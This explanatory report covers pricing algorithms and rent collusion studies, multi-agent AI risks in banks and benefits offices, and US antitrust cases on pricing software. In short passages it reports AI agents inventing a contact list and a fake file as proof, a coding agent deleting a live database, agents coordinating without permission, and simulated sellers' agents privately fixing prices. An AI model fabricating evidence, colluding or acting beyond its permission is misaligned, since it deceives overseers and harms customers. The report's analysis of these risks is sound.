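Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about who used the software. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify property managers that had adopted it. They then matched these managers to yearly data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The data covered about 37,000 apartment buildings in 2019, a quarter of which used pricing software. Almost all of that software came from RealPage, which bought its main competitor, LRO, in December 2017 and later faced lawsuits over its software.

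Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommendations. The software could raise rents by estimating market conditions more accurately than a manager would, or by recommending rents that maximise the joint profit of all the buildings that use it.

In a recession, software that tracks the market well should cut rents quickly and fill apartments, while coordination should keep rents higher and leave more apartments empty. From 2008 to 2010, buildings using the software had lower rents and fewer vacancies than similar buildings without it, so the software did respond to the market. From 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more vacancies. In a recovery, both explanations would lead to this result, so the later data cannot distinguish between them.

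Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods. As more buildings adopt the software, better forecasts should move adopters' rents and occupancy in the same direction, while coordination should raise rents and lower occupancy. Adopters with more neighbours using the same software charged higher rents and had more vacancies, but neighbours using the competing software made no significant difference. Higher costs in the neighbourhoods where the software spread could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also tested which explanation better accounts for costs.

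Suppose two similar buildings charge $1,500 and $1,475, and only the more expensive one has neighbours on the same software. If each owner maximises its own profit, the demand model might give both buildings a markup of $450, which implies costs of $1,050 and $1,025. If users of the software maximise joint profit, the more expensive building's markup might be $475 while the other's stays at $450, which implies that both have costs of $1,025. The assumption of joint profit maximisation can therefore explain the difference in rents without also assuming that costs are higher where neighbours share software.

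Calder-Wang and Kim made this kind of comparison in ten cities. For 2009 to 2017, the data fit joint profit maximisation better than individual profit maximisation among RealPage's users and, separately, among LRO's. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 threshold for significance. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the two years after the acquisition, when the programs still ran separately, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all users from competition.

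The two models' markups differed by $25 a month per apartment in 2019. This is a calculated difference, not an observed rent increase. Across 4.2 million apartments, it comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out rent increases by landlords who don't use the software but raise their rents in response.

The White House's *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) also estimates what coordination would cost, without testing whether it happened, and takes its demand estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. It therefore does not independently confirm their findings.

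### Shared data or coordination

A test that favours joint profit maximisation does not show how the rents came about. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software. They note that its developers might have programmed it to maximise joint profit, but that a simple statistical error could have a similar effect. If the program underestimated how many tenants leave when rents rise, it would recommend rents that were too high and looked coordinated.

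The test also assumes that a landlord considers only the current year. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that sharing occupancy data can strengthen competition, because landlords then compete under actual conditions instead of average ones. A PYMNTS article drawing on their work points out that a landlord who leaves an apartment empty may be waiting for a tenant who will pay more. If waiting is worth more in neighbourhoods with many adopters, the test could misclassify this waiting as coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that most leases last a year or more, so timing matters less than it does for hotel rooms or flights.

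Evidence from petrol retailing also shows that shared data do not always raise prices. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a market where margins rose after one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices, following an antitrust settlement. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them quickly, so it is in effect committed to its own price. Brown and MacKay's slow retailer softens competition in much the same way.

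Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to measure how much of the increase in rents better information alone could explain. Their preliminary abstract from January gives no estimates.

### Job advertisements and markups

*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study, covering most of the American economy, but it measures adoption least directly. Its measure is based on online job postings that mention pricing and require AI skills. The share of pricing jobs that required AI skills rose from 0.12% in 2010 to a peak of 1.61% in 2021, and was 1.34% in early 2024.

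Public companies that posted AI pricing jobs had faster growth in sales, employment and markups than those that didn't. According to the Kansas City Fed, a one percentage point rise in a firm's share of AI pricing jobs is associated with 0.3% more cumulative growth in markups. The adopters were already larger and more productive in 2010, so they might have grown faster anyway.

Job postings also miss firms that buy their pricing software from a vendor, such as RealPage's customers. Even for firms that build their own, postings can give the wrong date of adoption. Uber began to automate its surge prices around 2012, but its first postings for AI pricing jobs appeared in 2013, because engineers outside the pricing team did the early work.

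Adams and colleagues explain the higher markups with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. In the model, the firm's markup rises even though it has no competitors to collude with, so a link between AI pricing and higher markups is not by itself evidence of collusion.

### Has anyone found autonomous collusion in a live market?

No study has yet isolated autonomous collusion by deployed pricing software. To do so, researchers would have to show that each seller's software worked independently, learned its strategy without human design, and reacted to rivals in ways that made undercutting unprofitable. The study of German gas stations comes closest, because margins rose only where all the competing stations had adopted pricing software. But the researchers could not tell whether those stations shared a vendor, or what the software was programmed to do. On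 Amazon, people wrote the rules that raised prices, and in the rental market, coordination appeared only among customers of the same vendor.

More price records would not solve this problem. Researchers would need to know which program each station used and test how the program responds to a forced price cut, as Tran and Yu did in simulated markets.

### Field effects and simulated effects

The table puts the main results on a common scale. The petrol prices are based on an assumed margin of 8 cents, as in the earlier example. The rental figures are based on an assumed rent of $1,500 and Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of how strongly tenants respond to rents.

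| Market | Compared with | Increase in price | Increase in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated market, monopoly price | Competitive price | 31% | 96% |
| Simulated Q-learners, most common price | Competitive price | 21% | 65% |
| Simulated GPT-4 agents, volume wording | Competitive price | 15% | 46% |
| German petrol, all local stations adopt | Markets with no adopters | 2.5% | Almost 40% |
| German petrol, average adopter | No adoption | 1% | 15% |
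| Amazon, resetting with few competitors | Before resetting | 11% | Not reported |
| US rentals, users of the same software | Each owner maximises own profit | 2% | 5% |

The largest effect on petrol margins is close to the effect of the GPT-4 agents. Drivers pay only slightly more because most of the price of petrol is cost and tax. The petrol estimate probably understates how far prices were above the competitive level, since stations without the software may already have been charging more than the competitive price.

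The rental effect is much smaller, partly because most tenants have other options. In the simulated two-firm market, 89% of the customers a firm loses after a small price rise go to its only rival. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, only 21% of the tenants who leave a building choose another in the dataset, and not all of those buildings use the same software. Landlords who coordinate therefore win back few of the tenants that a higher rent drives away. The PYMNTS article adds that nearly full buildings have little room for a rival's tenants, which also reduces the gain from coordinating.

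People may also weaken the effect. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. When participants handed over their pricing completely, prices were higher at first but fell in later games. Participants who could override the algorithm often did, and others undercut it, which discouraged further adoption. This matters less where users leave the software alone, as vendors say most German petrol stations with such software do. Landlords reportedly accept most of their software's recommendations.

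Real markets also contain different kinds of pricing software. Bichler and colleagues expect language-model agents to compete with older learning programs and fixed rules, whereas most simulations give every seller the same kind of agent. There is no known field study of language-model pricing. The rental data end in 2019, and most of the German stations classed as adopters changed their pricing method in 2017, so the strongest field evidence comes from an earlier generation of software.

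## AI agents in banks and public bodies: surveys, official analyses and incidents

Pricing software makes one kind of decision, but a bank or public body could use agents at every stage of its work, from reading a form to approving a payment. Its results would then depend on how well the agents check and correct one another. Organisations have long relied on formal controls for this, such as audit trails and rules that stop one person from both requesting and approving a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that many of these controls carry over to agents. But organisations staffed by people also have safeguards that nobody designed, because staff disagree with each other, ask awkward questions, worry about their reputations and take time over their work.

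### Safeguards that agents weaken

Fifty loan officers who read the same vague rule will apply it in different ways. An applicant whom one branch refuses may succeed at another, and managers can see from the inconsistency that the rule is unclear. Agents running on one model would probably all read the rule the same way. The bank would lose that variety of judgment, and its figures would look reassuringly consistent even if that reading was wrong. However, once somebody finds the error, one change to the instructions can correct it in every branch.

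AI agents often accept odd work from other agents that a human colleague could query or refuse. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a chain of three agents, in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues also cite research in which adding one persuasive agent that argued for a false answer cut a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

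In 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, a Claude agent created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from more than one developer.

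Human offices are also slow, which limits the damage from a new fault. Suppose 20 agents each decide 120 cases an hour and two people each review 12 an hour, or 1% of the decisions in total. If a new fault affects one case in a hundred, the reviewers will come across their first bad case after about four hours on average. By then the agents will have decided about 10,000 cases and got about 100 of them wrong. Twenty caseworkers who each decided two cases an hour would have made fewer than two such errors in that time. The reviewers also have to recognise the bad case. Reid and colleagues point out that people who approve a long series of automated decisions come to trust them too much and stop forming their own view.

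An office could add another agent to check decisions, but a checker helps most when it makes different mistakes. Suppose a decision agent gets 5% of cases wrong and an independent checker catches nine in ten of those errors, leaving 0.5% of cases wrong. If the checker would make half of the same errors itself, it misses those and catches nine in ten of the rest, leaving 2.75% wrong. Even different models can make the same errors. A study of more than 350 language models, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

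Agents can also get around a division of duties. An agent without authority to release a payment may ask one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as a legitimate instruction. A bank clerk might comply too, but would risk dismissal. Reid and colleagues note that such deterrents don't apply to agents, whose identities may last only as long as a task.

Someone at the bank still has to answer for the payment, and that may be hard to arrange. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is split among the companies in an AI system's supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses. A company in between may have adapted the model without realising that it created a new risk. Regulation usually assumes that the person responsible can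 foresee and control the risks. If nobody in the chain can do both, holding one company fully responsible makes it liable for risks it could not foresee or control.

Agents could make some failures easier to trace, because software can record every step, while people forget or cover up what they did. Reid and colleagues distinguish incomplete records, which better record-keeping can fix, from a harder problem, in which the record is complete but no single step caused the harm.

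### A hypothetical benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an intake agent, a decision agent and a review agent, all running on the same model. The office pays claimants £150 a week, minus 50p for every pound they earn above £100 a week. Its form used to ask for weekly earnings. A new version asks for "earnings this period" and has a separate box for how often the claimant is paid.

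1. A claimant who is paid every four weeks enters £800. The correct weekly figure is £200, which would leave a benefit of £100. The intake agent overlooks the new box and records weekly earnings of £800.
2. The decision agent receives that figure without the form. It applies the rule correctly and cuts the benefit to zero.
3. The review agent receives the form as well as the decision. Because it runs on the same model, it misreads the form in the same way, finds that the arithmetic is right and approves the decision.
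4. A human supervisor checks ten of the day's 1,000 decisions. One in ten claimants is paid every four weeks, so the sample contains about one wrong decision. The supervisor sees that the agents agreed and lets it stand.
5. Two weeks later, the claimant complains about the missing payment. A complaints agent finds recorded earnings of £800 and an approved review, treats both as established facts and rejects the complaint.
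6. An adviser at a local charity notices that several clients have the same problem and calls the office. By then, ten working days of decisions have cost 1,000 households £100 a week each.

Investigators then look for the cause. The team that redesigned the form did not know how the intake agent would read it. The vendor had tested the model on the old form, and the office manager had approved the system because it did well in those tests. The decision agent made no mistake. Each person made a defensible choice, but nobody was responsible for checking that the choices would work together.

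Some caseworkers would have misread the new form too, but others would have remembered that the claimant earned £200 a week the month before, or would have phoned to ask about the sudden rise. One of them would probably have complained about the form on the first day it was used.

The shared model matters most at the third step. Any model might have made the original mistake, but a reviewer with different weaknesses would have had a better chance of noticing the box. Passing information between agents in a fixed format, which Reid and colleagues recommend as one of the most effective controls, would not have helped, because £800 is a valid entry for weekly earnings. A simple rule that sent any fourfold rise in earnings to a person would have caught the error.

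### Earlier automation in government

Less evidence is available about agents in government than in finance. The best-documented failures come from older systems that followed fixed rules, and two of these failures involved government benefits.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. The system would calculate a debt the person did not owe. By late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million, covering about 470,000 debts.

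Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not precisely measure the benefit of human review. But the 44% error rate shows that human review may offer little protection once software has flagged a claim as fraudulent.

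Neither system used a language model, and people chose the rules behind both. Public bodies can therefore repeat an error thousands of times, and defend a bad rule for years, without AI agents. An agent might do better in some of these cases, since it could read a claimant's letter explaining that their work was seasonal. But it could also make errors that are harder to find. Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could show with simple arithmetic why it was wrong, but nobody can inspect a language model's reading of a form in the same way.

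### The Flash Crash of 2010

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is the clearest early case of automated systems making each other's behaviour worse. That afternoon, share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two main US market regulators, published a joint report on it that September.

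Markets were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, according to the regulators, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

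That rule works if high volume means that many people want to buy. If 50,000 contracts are traded in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. But high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. If such trading doubles the volume to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

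In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and finished the sale in about 20 minutes. A sale of similar size earlier that year, which relied partly on human judgment, had taken more than five hours.

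At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The disruption continued in individual shares, where many firms had withdrawn their usual offers to buy and sell. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

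The regulators' account leaves out a possible contributor, the London-based trader Navinder Sarao. In 2015 US authorities charged him with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to charges that included spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade.

The crash did not require the automated traders to learn, communicate or share a model. Each followed a rule that made sense for its owner in normal conditions, but their trades triggered one another faster than people could react. The crash is good evidence that speed can amplify a shock, but we can learn less from it about the risk that copies of one model all sell at the same moment for the same reason.

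### How autonomous AI in finance is

Ordinary algorithms still do most automated trading, and banks have so far given more advanced AI little authority. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, 55% of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) likewise reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions, such as whom to lend to, whom to insure or what to trade. The committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, said that firms found such systems too hard to interpret and predict, and thought the risks of using them for important decisions outweighed the gains.

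Three months later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, similarly reported in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations and completed their purchases themselves, though companies were working to automate that step.

Agents may be spreading faster in payments than in trading. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some customers of two large banks authorise an agent to complete a purchase. They also describe Allianz's Nemo, which assesses and settles simple insurance claims within set procedures. Both systems give agents some power over money, though usually only small sums at a time.

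In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and AI startups, and found that systems of deliberately linked agents were rare outside software development. When firms divided a task into stages, usually only one agent was active at a time, and it passed everything it had received to the next. The hypothetical benefits office is more exposed to misunderstandings than these systems were, because its intake agent passed on only one number. The consultation was small and did not measure how common each arrangement was.

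Reid and colleagues also found that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage, because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot list in advance. This agrees with the Bank's explanation for firms' caution. Adoption could therefore rise quickly if firms came to see agents as reliable, which is why the committee expected risks to grow.

### The Bank of England's concerns

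In April 2025, the Bank's committee set out four ways AI could threaten financial stability, and it used them again in its 2026 assessment.

Banks and insurers might rely on AI for their main decisions. If many lenders used models that underestimated the same risk, they would all make too many bad loans of the same kind, and each lender's results would look normal next to its rivals' until the borrowers defaulted.

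AI trading agents might also take similar positions and all try to sell in a crisis. The 2025 analysis raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. The planning programs in Dou's simulations behaved in a related way, creating bubbles and then profiting from them.

The third danger is that many firms depend on a few AI providers, so a failure at one could interrupt services across the industry. The fourth is that criminals could use AI to attack financial firms, or could attack the firms' own AI systems.

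In March 2026 the committee gave a reason firms might adopt agents too readily. A bank that uses agents to make payments gains from the lower costs but may not bear the full cost of any increase in fraud. A trading firm profits from reacting quickly, but everyone in the market suffers if prices become more prone to sudden moves. Decisions that make sense for each firm could therefore harm the system, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to study agents in payments and financial markets in more detail.

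Breeden also said that trading agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. Breeden thought it unlikely to be realistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes. This weakens a common reassurance about autonomous systems, that a person will oversee them. A firm can still ask people to approve large or irreversible actions, but it has to decide in advance which actions those are.

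By November 2026 the committee was examining what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. It warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market volatility and strain liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These are judgments about what could go wrong, and the Bank has not reported a market disturbance caused by AI agents. Evidence from simulations is mixed. Hansen and Lee's language models seldom followed the crowd, but Fu and colleagues' simulated depositors usually caused their bank to fail.

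### Who can act

Responsibility for preventing such failures depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the weakest set of rules that all agents in a system share.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process a claim | The insurer can change or stop every agent |
| Federated governance | Competing sellers' agents set prices in one marketplace | Each seller controls its own agent; the marketplace sets common rules and runs the shared systems |
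| Open environments | An agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | Each organisation controls only its own agent; anything more requires collective action, such as common standards |

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, so it can test them together, require them to exchange information in a fixed format, and shut them down. Most of the failures in the hypothetical benefits office involved agents under the office's own control, so it could have prevented them.

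When several organisations are involved, none can see the whole system. For example, two organisations' agents may both use a field called "deadline", which one organisation takes to mean when work must arrive and the other when it must be finished. The organisations can agree on definitions and joint tests, and the operator of the shared system can enforce some rules automatically. Reid and colleagues compare these measures to international aviation, where common rules let an aircraft cross between two countries' air traffic control systems.

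Collusion between sellers' agents also belongs in this tier. Unlike a misunderstanding, which usually hurts the organisations involved, collusion raises their profits at their customers' expense. Sellers have little reason to look for it, so Reid and colleagues argue that the shared rules must require them to monitor their agents. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may also be reluctant to enforce such a rule.

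In open environments, no operator writes the rules. An organisation can treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy, limit what its own agents may do, and help to develop standards for proving an agent's identity, but it cannot make others adopt those standards. Reid and colleagues describe the public infrastructure for this as largely immature.

An organisation may also be in a different tier than it expects. If a claimant uses a personal AI agent to fill in a form, the benefits office's system includes an agent that the office does not control. Even if the office has tested its own agents carefully, it may be unprepared for thousands of applications that personal agents have worded the same way.

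The tiers help identify who has the power to fix a problem, but not whether they will use it or whether the fix will work. Reid and colleagues list possible controls without recommending a particular set, and much of the research behind the list comes from laboratory tests.

### Expert estimates

Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have also asked experts for their judgment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, including multi-agent risks, which the study defines broadly to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures.

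The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments did nothing new to manage them. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave every risk, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5% chance even if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. They considered finance, information and national security the three most vulnerable sectors.

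These estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. The estimates are also hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe covers both a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, which is far more severe, so an expert who expects an expensive market failure could give the same answer as one who fears mass casualties.

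Some experts also doubted that multi-agent risks should be a separate category, and one described them as "more a catalyst of other risks". Under the survey's categories, a bank run accelerated by trading agents could count as a multi-agent failure, a lack of robustness or a failure of regulation.

### What incident records miss

The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, found that evidence from deployed systems is limited. It also concluded that agents' failures are especially risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene, and that interactions between agents add risks.

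Reid and colleagues note that the main public databases of AI incidents record harm only after it becomes public, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet. The cases that attract attention are dramatic ones, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, and many involve only one agent. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how, in 2026, groups of agents coordinated with one another without permission during security tests.

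Failures like the one in the hypothetical benefits office are much less likely to appear in these records. Each wrong decision looks like an ordinary dispute about one person's claim, and only someone who compares many cases would see the pattern. The office may then correct the form without reporting that its agents had failed together. The small number of recorded multi-agent failures in banks and public bodies is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare. The number is also small because these organisations have seldom connected their agents so far.

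## How competition law treats pricing algorithms

Sellers profit when their agents collude, so preventing collusion falls mainly to competition law. That law mostly governs how firms arrive at a price rather than how high the price is. A hotel may charge whatever its guests will pay, and it may raise its rates because it sees its rivals raising theirs, but it breaks the law if it agrees with them to do so. Courts and legislators are now working out what counts as an agreement when software recommends the rates.

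### Agreement in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because every contract restricts what the parties can do and a literal reading would ban ordinary business. They usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, an approach called the rule of reason. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn it without weighing its harms and benefits.

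Firms can agree without signing or even saying anything. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lists phrases that courts have used for the minimum needed for an agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Lawyers call an unspoken agreement tacit, and it is unlawful. What economists call tacit collusion needs no agreement and is usually lawful.

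Firms rarely put a conspiracy in writing, so plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence. But parallel conduct, in which competitors do the same thing at about the same time, is not enough by itself to prove one. Two petrol stations may both raise their prices because crude oil has become more expensive, or because each has watched the other and expects it to follow. Lawyers call the second case conscious parallelism, and it is also lawful.

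Plaintiffs therefore also need "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances. The first two prove little in a market with few sellers. Every seller would like higher prices, and each may avoid a price cut that looks profitable because it expects the others to match it.

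Competitors can also fix prices through a common partner, in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The partner is the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an agreement between the competitors is the rim. The spokes alone do not make a price-fixing agreement between competitors. In 1934, for example, the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that the chain had already shown. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy in 1939 without proof that the distributors had discussed the demand, because each knew that the others had received it and that the plan needed all of them.

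### What the law reaches

The law is clearest when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to apply those prices. The code made no legal difference because the sellers had already agreed to fix prices.

The law is less clear when the agents make the deal themselves, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did when they settled on minimum prices in a private channel. Their messages would be good evidence of an agreement, but the owners might not know about it. A company is normally responsible for what its employees agree to at work, and a court might treat its software the same way. A criminal case would be harder, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that criminal antitrust charges require proof of intent.

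When competitors buy pricing advice from one vendor, everything depends on whether there is a rim, and the hotel cases below turn on that.

Section 1 probably does not cover independent agents that learn to keep prices high. The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations exchanged no messages or promises, and nobody intended the result. An investigator could force one program to cut its price and show that a rival's program punishes the cut. This is the best evidence of collusion that economists have, but it would not show that the firms had agreed to anything.

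### The same software in two cities

Guests of casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City brought separate class actions over Rainmaker, a family of pricing software that the company Cendyn has owned since 2019. The software forecasts demand and recommends a rate for each room at least once a day. It can also load those rates directly into a hotel's booking system.

In both cases the trial judge dismissed the complaint before the plaintiffs could obtain the companies' documents. An appeals court reviewing such a dismissal assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim.

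| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court and date | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Hotels adopted the software | From 2004 to about 2014 | From 2004 to 2018 |
| Alleged acceptance of recommendations | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% |
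| Alleged use of private data | Each hotel supplied its own; no claim that Cendyn used it to advise rivals | Cendyn used all the hotels' current data to advise each of them |
| Alleged limits on overriding a price | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The Las Vegas plaintiffs originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy too, but they abandoned that claim during the appeal. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, therefore assumed that the hotels had chosen the software independently. On that assumption, each licence was an ordinary sales contract. It obliged a hotel to pay for advice, but it didn't limit what the hotel could charge or stop it from using another vendor.

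Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If the firm tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out. Prices rise, but each hotel still wants to win guests from the others. Bea added that pricing rooms to maximise profit "is how one competes".

The comparison is sound for the hotels' incentives, but shared advice can raise prices even when incentives stay the same. In Cao and Hu's model, retraining can lead a shared language model to recommend high prices to two sellers who would each earn more by undercutting. Under the reasoning in *Gibson*, those sellers would not have broken the law.

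The Atlantic City plaintiffs kept their hub-and-spoke claim, and the Third Circuit found it plausible. The hotels had all used the software since mid-2018, and in 2022 they together rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The complaint also alleged that each hotel knew its advice drew on its rivals' private data, and knew that the rivals knew the same. This resembles the case of the eight distributors, who could each see the names of the other seven. A former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

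The court gave particular weight to the hotels' failure to cut their rates. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Suppose a hotel rents 800 rooms at $150, and each guest spends another $100 on gambling. If the hotel cuts its rate to $140, it loses $8,000 on the existing guests. If the cut attracts 60 more guests, they bring in $14,400, so total revenue rises by $6,400. The court concluded that collusion would explain why no hotel made such cuts, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

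There are other explanations. If rivals match the cut and only 20 extra guests come, those guests bring in $4,800 and the hotel loses money, so it might leave its rate alone even without an agreement. US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the real increase in room rates was about 9%. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, and its rates showed no clear trend. These points don't make an agreement implausible, and plausibility was all that mattered at this stage, but they could matter a great deal at a trial.

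The hotels pointed out that they could reject any recommendation. The court replied that competitors who agree on prices are fixing them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. The International Center for Law & Economics, an industry-funded think tank, asked in its brief whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula are also conspiring. The court distinguished a spreadsheet that each station uses alone from a program that combines competitors' private data and then advises them all. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies. Under this test, if a man named Bob could not lawfully collect every firm's confidential plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either.

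The ruling does not establish that the hotels or Cendyn broke the law. The judges said they were making no assumptions about how the software works, and that the plaintiffs would face a higher burden at the next stage.

### Facts or law

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the two rulings are largely compatible and that the results differ because the allegations did. *Gibson* supports this view, since Bea noted that the court's analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and that an agreement to follow its advice would be unlawful even if the advice was optional. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged both that confidential information was shared and that the hotels agreed to follow the advice.

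Some of the difference remains, though. The New Jersey trial judge found the Atlantic City complaint much like the one in Las Vegas and concluded that it did not allege any pooling of data, but the Third Circuit found that allegation in several places. It also refused to make the plaintiffs explain how a secret program works before they had seen it. The appeals courts treated the 90% figure differently as well. Bea reasoned that hotels might accept advice so often because they trust it or find it convenient, while the Third Circuit held that the same figure helped to support an inference of agreement.

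The main legal rules are the same, but plaintiffs may now find it easier to get past the first stage in one part of the country than in another. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court had already declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Justices Won't Review Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Pricing Suit*), four months after the full Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider it. The Atlantic City case has gone back to the trial court.

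Evidence can show how pricing software uses private data, and this can affect the outcome of a case. In October 2024, a California state judge ruled for Yardi, which sells software to landlords, after evidence indicated that its program did not use rivals' confidential data. Two months later, a federal judge in Washington state allowed a *per se* price-fixing claim against Yardi to go ahead on the allegations alone.

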